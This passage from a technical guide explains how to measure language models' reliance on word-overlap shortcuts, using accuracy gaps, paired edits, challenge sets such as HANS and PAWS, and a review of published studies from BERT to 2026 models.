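The gap is necessarily small when overall accuracy is close to 100%. If a model gets 98% of a benchmark right, the gap between its two halves can't exceed 4 points, even if every error is in the hard half. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models. Many older reading and NLI benchmarks are saturated or nearly so, which makes them poorly suited to comparing shortcut reliance between current models.

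High accuracy on the hard subset is still informative, because it limits how often the shortcut can be causing errors. Even if the model gets everything else right, its reliance r in that subset can't exceed

> (1 − accuracy on the hard subset) / (1 − s_hard)

where s_hard is the shortcut's success rate on the hard examples where the model uses it. With 96% accuracy and a shortcut that works half the time, at most 8% of the hard answers come from the shortcut. The model might still use it much more often on easy examples, where it rarely causes errors.

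The choice of measure also matters most when accuracy is close to 100%. The table compares the gap and the relative drop with an error ratio, which is the error rate on the hard subset divided by the error rate on the easy subset.

| Easy / hard accuracy | Accuracy gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 80% | 10 points | 11.1% | 2.0 |
| 95% / 90% | 5 points | 5.3% | 2.0 |
| 98% / 96% | 2 points | 2.0% | 2.0 |
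| 60% / 58% | 2 points | 3.3% | 1.05 |

If the first three rows were successive versions of a model, the shrinking gap would suggest that low overlap had become much less of a problem. The error ratio would not change, because each version makes twice as many errors on the hard subset as on the easy one. Both results are correct, since the gap measures how many more answers per hundred are wrong on the hard subset, and the error ratio measures how strongly the remaining errors concentrate there.

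The accuracy gap is the best default because the equation for r relates it directly to reliance. The error ratio is a useful addition when both accuracies are above about 90%, but it needs its own error bar. With 500 examples in each subset, accuracies of 98% and 96% correspond to 10 and 20 errors, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.2. A few wrong reference answers could also account for much of the difference. The relative drop is almost equal to the gap when accuracy is high, so it doesn't solve the ceiling problem.

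Shinoda and colleagues' development scores show how the measures can disagree on real data. BERT-base and BERT-large have almost the same gap, 8.4 and 8.3 points. But BERT-base's error rate is 1.4 times as high on the hard subset as on the easy one, and BERT-large's is 1.6 times as high. The larger model therefore looks slightly worse by the ratio of error rates, although the difference between the two ratios is small enough to be chance. If a paper reports the accuracy and number of examples for each subset, readers can calculate any of these measures and its error bar.

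## Confirming a gap by changing the examples

Even a gap too large to be chance shows only that accuracy varies with overlap. The high-overlap and low-overlap examples are different questions, so any other difference between them could cause the gap unless the analysis adjusts for it. A more direct test compares two versions of the same question that differ in overlap but have the same answer. The passage and the answer's position in it stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy.

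The edit can be very small. In "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", replacing "recreational use" with "entertainment", a word from the passage, raises the overlap from 0.29 to 0.38 (5/13) without changing the answer, "business". BERT-base got the original question wrong. If it gets the new version right, the change of wording caused the improvement.

However, the edit also removes the need to recognise a synonym, so the new version is slightly easier even for a reader who doesn't rely on matching words. Paired editing removes most confounds, but the experimenter still needs people's answers to both versions to fully separate the effect of overlap from that of vocabulary.

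### Paired editing step by step

1. Draw examples at random from the benchmark. If the experimenter picks only questions that the model got wrong, almost any edit will seem to help, because a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right.
2. Rewrite the question or the hypothesis to raise or lower its overlap, and leave the other text alone. A person or a language model can do this, or a program like the synonym replacement that Shinoda and colleagues applied to training questions.
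3. Compute the overlap score again and discard edits that did not move it.
4. Have someone answer the new version without seeing the old answer, and keep the pair only if the two answers agree.
5. Run the model on both versions and compare the results item by item.

Here are invented results for 300 pairs:

| | Low-overlap version right | Low-overlap version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High-overlap version right | 225 | 30 |
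| High-overlap version wrong | 12 | 33 |

The model gets 85% of the high-overlap versions right and 79% of the low-overlap ones, a gap of 6 points. It gets only the high-overlap version right in 30 pairs and only the low-overlap version right in 12, so McNemar's test gives z = (30 − 12) / √42, or 2.8. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 300 questions, the gap would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Detecting a 6-point gap with 80% power takes about 300 pairs like these, or about 640 questions in each of two separate subsets.

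If the model gives probabilities, the experimenter can also measure how far each edit moves the probability of the right answer. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √n. This can detect shifts too small to change any answers. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) instead measure a shortcut's strength by the average change in log-odds. On that scale, a fall from 90% to 80% counts as 0.81 and a fall from 98% to 96% as 0.71, so the effect is easier to see when accuracy is high.

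An edit can also lower accuracy by making the text strange. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test in which other researchers added "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. This can't change the label, and it lowers the word coverage of the sledding hypothesis from 1.0 to 0.78 (7/9). But the ending is so unusual that it might cause errors regardless of overlap. To check for this, a control edit can add "and a hill is a hill", which is just as odd but lowers coverage only to 0.89 because the premise contains "hill". If both endings reduce accuracy equally, overlap is probably not the reason.

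Another check is to lower overlap on some questions and raise it on others. Suppose accuracy falls 8 points on the first set and rises 4 points on the second. If the change in overlap shifts accuracy by o points and clumsy rewriting lowers it by w points either way, then o + w = 8 and o − w = 4, so o is 6 and w is 2. This assumes the rewrites are equally clumsy in both directions, but Matton and colleagues warn that an editor may need only a small substitution for one version and a longer, less fluent rewrite for another.

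### HANS and PAWS

Paired edits change the overlap while keeping the answer the same. The best-known challenge sets for overlap instead keep overlap high and vary the answer. This adds high-overlap non-entailments and non-paraphrases, of which ordinary benchmarks contain very few.

For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each of three suspected rules (matching words, copied phrases and copied clauses). The rule gives the right answer in half the templates and the wrong answer in the rest. A program filled each template 1,000 times. In one pair, the premise is "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" and the hypothesis is "The banker stopped the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow. The researchers chose nouns that could plausibly do or undergo every action, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being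 absurd, as it could with "The book read the student".

HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, though three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), while the models got nearly all the entailments right and most of the non-entailments wrong. General difficulty would lower accuracy on both kinds of example, so the models' uneven errors are better evidence of a shortcut than their low scores are.

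PAWS does the same for paraphrase detection. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Zhang and colleagues made such pairs with a program that rearranged a sentence's words within its grammatical pattern. The program kept the result if a language model rated it about as natural as the original. Most of these swaps change the meaning. For the Wikipedia part of the dataset, they also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly gives paraphrases. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four of five human judges agreed.

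Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's Quora training data raised its accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS from 33% to 85% without lowering its score on Quora. The model could therefore use word order, but few of the Quora training pairs required it.

SugarCrepe++, a newer set that Rizwan and colleagues used, combines both kinds of contrast. Each item has two captions that correctly describe an image in different words, and a third that has similar wording but is wrong.

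### Model size and training length

Bandel and colleagues used HANS and PAWS to test whether larger models and longer training reduce reliance on overlap. Their HEUR score uses only high-overlap examples and is accuracy on the consistent ones minus accuracy on the inconsistent ones. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.

No such set existed for reading comprehension, so they built ALSQA from SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions to SQuAD that the passage can't answer. Crowd workers rewrote low-overlap questions in the passage's words. They had to keep the meaning and, for unanswerable questions, the reason there was no answer. ALSQA has 365 questions, about half of them answerable. According to one passage, nearly all full-size American cars had shrunk by 1979, and Chrysler stopped making large luxury sedans after the 1981 model year.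 This answers "By which year did full sized American cars shrink to be smaller?" but not "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" A model that classifies a question as answerable whenever its words appear in the passage gets the second one wrong.

Each number is the median of six training runs. The first number in each cell is the result after one epoch, and the second is the result after six epochs. Benchmark accuracy is measured on the ordinary development set, and the NLI rows use only the part of HANS that tests word overlap.

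| Task and model | Benchmark accuracy | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
| NLI, BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| NLI, RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 7.2 |
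| Paraphrase, RoBERTa-base | 89.4 → 91.6 | 93.7 → 90.1 | 9.3 → 21.9 | 84.4 → 68.2 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa-large | 89.1 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 94.8 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 76.0 → 70.9 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA-base | 90.0 → 91.8 | 89.3 → 89.5 | 17.5 → 35.1 | 71.8 → 54.4 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA-large | 90.8 → 92.5 | 98.4 → 93.7 | 23.9 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 51.7 |
| Answerability, ELECTRA-base | 83.5 → 83.5 | 90.8 → 90.5 | 53.7 → 54.6 | 37.1 → 35.9 |
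| Answerability, ELECTRA-large | 90.3 → 91.0 | 89.5 → 91.1 | 71.4 → 72.3 | 18.1 → 18.8 |

(For RoBERTa-large on NLI, the paper prints a final HEUR of 4.2, but its two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

Longer training changed BERT-base's MNLI accuracy by only 0.7 points, while its HEUR fell by 75 points. MNLI accuracy alone would not have shown how much the model's treatment of high-overlap pairs had changed.

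But BERT-base's average accuracy over the two groups rose only from about 50%, which is what guessing gives, to 53%, because its consistent accuracy fell by 35 points while its inconsistent accuracy rose by 40. After six epochs it no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it still could hardly distinguish the two kinds of pair. RoBERTa-base's HEUR fell by a similar amount, but its average rose from about 55% to 87%. A low HEUR can therefore come from understanding or from guessing, and the two accuracies are needed to tell which.

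The effects of model size and training length also differ by task. On NLI, both helped. On answerability, the larger model had about half the HEUR of the smaller one, but extending training from one epoch to six made almost no difference. On paraphrases, longer training lowered HEUR by 5 to 23 points, while size had no consistent effect. ELECTRA-large, the best model on PAWS, reached only 56.6% accuracy.

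Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, including the few that contradict the shortcut. To support this, they measured how well models of different sizes predict 3,000 unseen sentences. The larger models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% to 8% lower than the smaller models' on common kinds of sentence, and 15% to 33% lower on improbable sentences. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly.

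### Natural and constructed examples disagree

Joshi and colleagues tested the same models on HANS and on the MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

| | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

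RoBERTa-large seems to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, where the gap between the two labels is 43.7 points. The gap almost disappears on the natural pairs, falling to 3.5 points.

One possible reason is that the natural subset contains few of the pairs that would expose the shortcut. An 80% overlap threshold includes hypotheses that add a new word, and adding one was enough to remove most of BERT's bias on SNLI. BERT's accuracy on SNLI non-entailments just below full overlap was 83.0%, very close to BERT-base's 82.5% here. Dropped negations may also make some of MNLI's fully covered non-entailments easier to identify.

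Joshi and colleagues favour another explanation, that HANS adds difficulties of its own. Changing the label while keeping overlap high means changing something else in the example, which the model must also handle. For example, "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail that they did, but MNLI has few sentences with such adverbs. Scores on HANS do vary with the grammar. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, BERT got 39% of the non-entailments right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, although every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise in both cases.

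Both explanations are probably partly right. BERT also failed on SNLI's full-overlap non-entailments, which people wrote, so the failure doesn't depend on templates. Unfamiliar grammar also can't easily explain why nearly all the errors go in one direction, unless the model falls back on overlap when it can't parse a sentence. That would still be a shortcut, but one that affects few ordinary examples. In that case, the HANS result shows how the model behaves when it has few other usable cues, and the MNLI result is a better guide to how much the shortcut lowers accuracy on the benchmark. Using only natural examples with full overlap would make the comparison fairer, if there are enough of them.

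### Replacing names with placeholders

Recent studies apply paired editing to much larger models and to other kinds of shortcut. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests whether language models answer questions about cause and effect from the numbers supplied or from what they already associate with the words. One question gives the probability of an alarm ringing as 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. The edited version replaces the variable names with X1, X2 and so on, but keeps the numbers. Each name gets the same placeholder wherever it recurs, so the overlap between the parts of a question hardly changes, and the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of word overlap.

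The questions with probabilities come from CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Yu and Zhou also used 274 multiple-choice questions from CRASS about what would have happened otherwise, and 1,000 questions from e-CARE about everyday causes. CRASS and e-CARE don't list variables, so the program replaced every noun.

They tested five small models and nine large open-weight ones, which they call frontier models. They did not test closed models such as Claude and GPT. The table below shows the large models' accuracy gaps in percentage points, calculated as accuracy on the original examples minus accuracy on the edited ones. The CLadder column covers questions about the effect of an intervention.

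| Model | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.8 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.8 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Hermes-3-405B | −0.8 | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.2 | 32.1 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.8 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.0 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| Average | 6.7 | 29.6 | 18.1 |

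The five small models had an average gap of 7.6 points on CLadder, so scale made little difference there. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had gaps of 3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points, all smaller than the large models' averages.

Yu and Zhou go too far in concluding that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. The edits also make the questions harder, and on CRASS and e-CARE they may remove information a reader needs. The same edit would turn the COPA question about the broken toe into "The X1 broke his X2", with the alternatives "He got a X3 in his X4" and "He dropped a X5 on his X6". A person might still guess right, but wouldn't know that X5 is a hammer. Knowledge about hammers is part of what a test of everyday causes measures, so a drop in accuracy without it is not evidence of a shortcut. On e-CARE, edits that replaced up to two nouns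 turned right answers into wrong ones 21% of the time, compared with 37% for edits that replaced eight or more. We would expect this increase if the models relied on associations, but we would also expect it if the questions had lost more information.

The edit sometimes damages the text of CLadder questions, which could otherwise still be answered from the numbers they contain. The edited coffee question reads "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" because the program treated "drinking" as a variable. In another example, the original question is about freckles, which the edit replaces with X3 where the probabilities are given. The edited question is instead about X2, which stands for the word "treatment", so it can no longer be answered from the numbers. Yu and Zhou print only three examples, chosen for their large drops in confidence, so we can't tell from them how common such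 damage is.

The study had two controls. The edit did not lower the five small models' average accuracy on CLadder questions that already used made-up words, and it made no difference on questions about plain association. But the models were already close to the 50% guessing rate on both, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if the edit made the questions much harder. Giving people the original and edited versions would be a better control, but the study involved no human participants. The CLadder gap is good evidence that familiar words help these models, but it is still unclear how much of the gap comes from shortcuts.

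### Removing one suspected cue at a time

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for text classifiers, including the search for suspected shortcuts. GPT-4o reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can run on any example. A statistical test then keeps patterns that correlate with one label in two separate parts of the data. Of 625 proposals, the pipeline selected ten, and three of these measure word overlap.

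For each pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. The researchers then measure how much the edits lower the probability the classifier gives the label the pattern suggests. They count a pattern as exploited if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p below 0.01.

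These results are for the overlap patterns, all of which suggest entailment. The number of pairs is the number of distinct examples in the t-test.

| Pattern | Pairs | Average change in probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 106 | −15.0 points |
| More than 50% of the shorter text's words shared | 188 | −13.2 points |
| Jaccard above 0.4 | 141 | −11.4 points |

BERT and RoBERTa exploited all three in every training run. Of the ten patterns, BERT exploited nine and RoBERTa six. The test did not confirm that either model exploited the pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label ("always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis), but with only 27 pairs it could easily have missed a real effect.

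These edits may also change an example's difficulty, or even its right answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 kept their label. The other five had changed too much in meaning, for example because "never" had become "rarely", although a more lenient reading would accept all of them. If a tenth of the edited entailments had really become neutral, a perfect model's probability of entailment would fall by about 10 points on average, which is close to the falls in the table. The reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, too few to estimate how often the overlap edits changed the label. Even when the label holds, an entailment in different words can be harder to recognise.

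Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else in the text fixed. An edit also often removes several patterns at once, as when one rewrite of an example about temples in Nepal removed four. They therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The estimate for overlap would be firmer if people labeled both versions and researchers dropped every pair whose label changed.

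### When to sort and when to edit

Sorting is enough to support a claim about where a model fails, such as "this model is less accurate on questions that share few words with the passage". It is also enough for a first look at many suspected shortcuts, or for choosing which of several models to examine more closely. These uses don't require knowing why accuracy falls, but the gap must still be larger than chance would produce, and the labels must be balanced.

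Showing that shared words cause the model's answers requires editing the examples, especially if people also do worse on the low-overlap examples or the inconsistent cells are nearly empty. Sorting can suggest shortcuts that edits don't confirm. Before making edits, Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether each classifier too often gave the label suggested by a pattern when an example contained that pattern but had a different correct label. All ten patterns passed this check for RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only six.

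It makes sense to sort the examples first and edit them only if the gap remains after checking for label, difficulty and chance. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since writing and checking the edits in that study cost about $7 in model fees. Most of the remaining work is having people answer both versions. If their accuracy stays level and the model's falls, that is good evidence that the model relies on overlap. If both fall by the same amount, the edit has probably only made the questions harder.

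## What these comparisons have found about models

Most published comparisons test question-answering models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained on SQuAD. Among these, larger models usually have smaller accuracy gaps, but training methods meant to remove a shortcut often leave its gap in place. There is much less evidence on large language models, and very little of it comes from sorting a benchmark by overlap.

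### Model size and training data

Mikula and colleagues trained five models on SQuAD and measured each one's Prediction bias on seven features. Three are overlap scores. The other four are the answer's length, the sentence it appears in, its position relative to the question's subject, and how many names in the passage fit the question, such as people's names for a "Who" question.

BERT-base had the most bias overall. Increasing model size gave the largest improvement, with RoBERTa-large's Prediction bias averaging 1.2 points lower than RoBERTa-base's. This agrees with Bandel and colleagues' NLI results, but the difference is small, and the pattern did not hold for answer length. Mikula and colleagues trained each model only once, so retraining could reverse the order of models with such similar scores.

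They also tested two models that had been trained on many tasks at once, without training them further. Flan-T5, trained on more than 1,800 tasks, had an average bias almost as low as people's. T0 had more bias than the models trained on SQuAD. Flan-T5's tasks included SQuAD and T0's did not, so we can't tell whether Flan-T5's lower bias came from the variety of its tasks or from training on SQuAD.

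Training data also affected bias. Training RoBERTa-large on AdversarialQA, whose writers had tried to fool a model, instead of SQuAD reduced its bias on every feature where that bias exceeded the human level. Training on TriviaQA increased every bias found in the SQuAD-trained model.

This is one of the better-controlled studies. Prediction bias accounts for chance, the human reference accounts for difficulty, and the label confound hardly arises when the answer is a span of text. The main weakness is that the researchers chose each threshold to maximise a model's bias on the same data used to measure that bias.

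### Debiasing without a smaller gap

Mikula and colleagues then tried three ways to make BERT-base less biased, applying each to one feature at a time. Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller of the two groups until the groups are equal. LearnedMixin is a version of product of experts that learns how much weight to give the biased model. Confidence regularisation trains BERT to match the probabilities of an ordinary "teacher" model, after lowering the teacher's confidence on examples where a biased model gives the correct answer a high probability.

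The researchers also tested whether these methods helped the resulting models on three other datasets. The table gives the average change in F1 over the six features they reported.

| Method | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (F1) | 29.8 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

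Confidence regularisation did best by these scores, but it increased the bias it targeted in two cases. When it targeted the distance between the answer and the question's words, F1 on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points and Prediction bias on that feature rose by 1.1. When it targeted shared words, F1 rose by an average of 1.5 points over the three datasets and Prediction bias rose by 0.9. Resampling was the only method that consistently reduced the bias it targeted, but it barely improved accuracy on other datasets.

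The rises in bias are small enough that another training run might not repeat them, but there is no sign of the fall in bias that would explain a gain of 7.5 points. Confidence regularisation also improved F1 on NaturalQuestions by at least 3.9 points whichever feature it targeted. The gains are therefore more likely to come from a general effect of the training, such as making BERT less overconfident, than from the removal of any one shortcut. The 7.5-point gain is also a favourable case, because the researchers had tuned the method's settings on the feature targeted there.

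### Why accuracy on another dataset can miss a shortcut

Researchers often test whether a model has learned a task properly by running it on a dataset from a different source. Štefánik and colleagues checked how well this test works for ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD. They trained five of the models themselves and chose the other five from among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

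They ranked the models by exact match on each of five other datasets and, for each of five shortcuts, by the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut does not apply. Three of the shortcuts are based on overlap, one on answer length, and one on picking the first named entity of the right type. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no correlation.

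The last column of this table, from a second experiment, shows RoBERTa-large's average drop on SQuAD when trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

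The paper reports τ for TriviaQA as 0.81 in a figure and 0.87 in a table. Recalculating it from the ten models' published scores gives 0.81. The same calculation confirms the paper's value of 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, the dataset on which confidence regularisation had looked good.

With only ten models, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.25 when two rankings are unrelated, so the values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions could be chance, and the differences among the top four rows mean little. High agreement also doesn't prove that a dataset exposes shortcuts. Stronger models tend to score higher everywhere and have smaller drops, which would produce some agreement even if the new dataset tested no shortcuts. Even accuracy on SQuAD itself, where the shortcuts usually work, gives a τ of 0.70.

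Štefánik and colleagues warn that choosing a model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions can mean getting one that depends 23% more on shortcuts. T5-large scores highest on both datasets, but its average drop over the five shortcuts is 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large, the lowest of the ten models. By these figures, T5-large's drop is 29% larger than ELECTRA-large's, or ELECTRA-large's is 22% smaller than T5-large's.

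Most of that difference comes from answer length, where the two models' drops are 15.0% and 11.0%. Without answer length, the average drops are 2.1% and 1.8%. T5-large has the smallest drop of all ten models on the distance between the answer and the question's words. Answer length is also the only feature on which people had a considerable gap in the earlier study. Štefánik and colleagues controlled for chance but did not subtract a human gap. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about word matching.

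Their broader point, that a new dataset can share the old one's shortcuts, is better supported. The equation for accuracy, r·s + (1 − r)·c, shows why this matters. Suppose two models are right 80% of the time when they don't use the shortcut. The first uses it for 30% of its answers and the second for 10%. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time on the new dataset, the first model scores 83% and the second 81%, so the model that relies more on the shortcut looks better. If the shortcut is right only 40% of the time, they score 68% and 76%, so accuracy on a new dataset can expose reliance only if the shortcut fails there often enough.

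The training experiment suggests that datasets often share shortcuts. Training on TriviaQA produced a drop almost five times as large as training on SQuAD, which would be surprising if SQuAD's shortcuts did not also work on TriviaQA's questions. But the table also shows that a dataset such as TriviaQA can be a good test and bad training material. Štefánik and colleagues found no property that reliably predicts how well a dataset will serve either purpose. They suspect that models rank differently on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions because of unusual formatting, such as markers between sections of the text.

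### Large language models without task training

A model that was never trained on SQuAD or MNLI may still have learned similar shortcuts from other data. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models from 2023 on the HANS challenge set, part of a collection called Shortcut Suite. Each cell below gives accuracy on examples where the right answer is entailment, then on examples where it is not.

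| Model and prompt | Matching words | Copied phrases | Copied clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, no examples | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B, three examples | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B, three examples with reasoning | 78.2 / 66.2 | 68.0 / 54.0 | 78.9 / 38.4 |

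GPT-4 had no trouble with hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words, but it still made errors when the hypothesis copied a whole phrase or clause. Some of these errors may be disagreements about meaning. For example, HANS labels "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" as not entailing "The student waited", but a casual reader could easily think it does.

LLaMA2-70B's results depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included three ordinary MNLI examples, the model answered "entailment" almost every time. Adding written reasoning to the examples reversed much of this effect. The same model may therefore have a different accuracy gap when tested with a different prompt.

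Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer without written reasoning. Their LLaMA2 results support this only when the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the gap between the two labels for matching words was 37 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 57 for the 13-billion and 26 for the 70-billion. HANS controls for label, but its templates create other problems. It has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen it in training.

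The 2025 metaphor study by Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri is closer to an overlap comparison. They tested seven open models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, on five NLI datasets containing metaphors, and had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model, fell on all five datasets after the rewrite, though it should have risen if metaphors were the main difficulty. The edit distance between premise and hypothesis also rose on all five, which means that overlap fell.

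| Dataset | Accuracy, original → literal | Mean edit distance | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% → 88.6% | 6 → 24 | 57 | 15 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% → 87.6% | 12 → 35 | 77 | 27 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% → 80.6% | 27 → 36 | 193 | 91 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% → 86.7% | 24 → 37 | 13 | 11 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% → 88.6% | 101 → 108 | 35 | 24 |

The last column follows from the published accuracies and the counts of new errors. McNemar's test applies because each pair appears in both versions, and it gives z values of about 5 or 6 for the first three datasets, well beyond what chance would produce, but only 0.4 for FLUTE and 1.4 for Meta4XNLI.

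Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. The evidence for overlap is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the rewriting also changed other things. In one example, "muse" became "model", so the premise no longer entailed that the woman was Chanel's muse. Qwen correctly answered that there was no entailment, but the researchers had kept the old labels, so the answer was scored as an error. They list such label changes as one of three types of error but don't say how common each was.

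The design of the datasets is also a reason to doubt that Qwen was matching words. IMPLI keeps overlap as high as possible in pairs that are not entailments, and the non-entailments in Figurative-NLI are literal versions of the premise with one verb replaced by its opposite. A model that answered "entailment" whenever most words matched would do badly on both datasets, but these are the two on which Qwen scored about 95%. One changed word in otherwise similar sentences may be easy to notice. Accuracy by overlap and label would help to settle this, but the study reports only averages for each dataset. Those averages don't settle it, because Meta4XNLI, the one dataset of natural sentences, has by far the largest edit distance and still comes third in accuracy.

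Rizwan and colleagues applied their three-sentence test to the internal representations of smaller models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. A model passes if its representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence that merely shares its words. Up to the middle layers, models did about equally well with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned versions improved faster in later layers, but still often failed when only a relation or an attribute had changed.

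These failures don't show that the models give wrong answers, since later layers or further reasoning could correct for them. One experiment did measure an effect on output, by changing a single fact stored in a model and then prompting the model about other facts. The model's most likely next word changed for 49.3% of the prompts that didn't share wording with the edited fact and 56.6% of those that did. The two sets of prompts had the same content in different words, so topic doesn't explain the difference.

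The metaphor study and the representation study both tested models much weaker than the best of 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models, but for reliance on words in the hypothesis that give away the label, and *Caliper* tested models by replacing familiar names. No published study seems to sort a standard benchmark by overlap, balance the labels and test a leading 2026 model.

### Finding facts in long texts

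The best recent evidence on word matching comes from tests that hide one fact in a long text and ask about it. In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues asked about the same facts in different ways. A direct question repeats the fact's wording. A one-hop question requires one piece of outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in, and a two-hop question requires two. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with texts of 32,000 tokens:

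| Question | Words match the fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 98.5% |
| One-hop | No | 56.2% |
| Two-hop | No | 25.9% |

Questions that need outside knowledge are harder at any text length, so the researchers also measured each model's accuracy on short texts. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, so it must have had the necessary knowledge but lacked a reliable way to find the relevant fact in a long text without matching words. Accuracy fell further when the text also contained a sentence that repeated words from the question but didn't answer it.

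This control is good but incomplete. People also find it harder to locate a sentence in a book without a keyword to look for, so length and missing overlap may combine to make a question difficult for any reader. Matching words is also a sensible way to search, so although NoLiMa shows how much models depended on it, that doesn't show they skipped the task.

For the best newer models, a lack of matching words is no longer much of an obstacle on questions that need only one inference (one-hop questions), even in texts several times as long as those on which GPT-4o failed. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used some of NoLiMa's facts in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. On one-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length, and GPT-5 still scored 94% at the longest.

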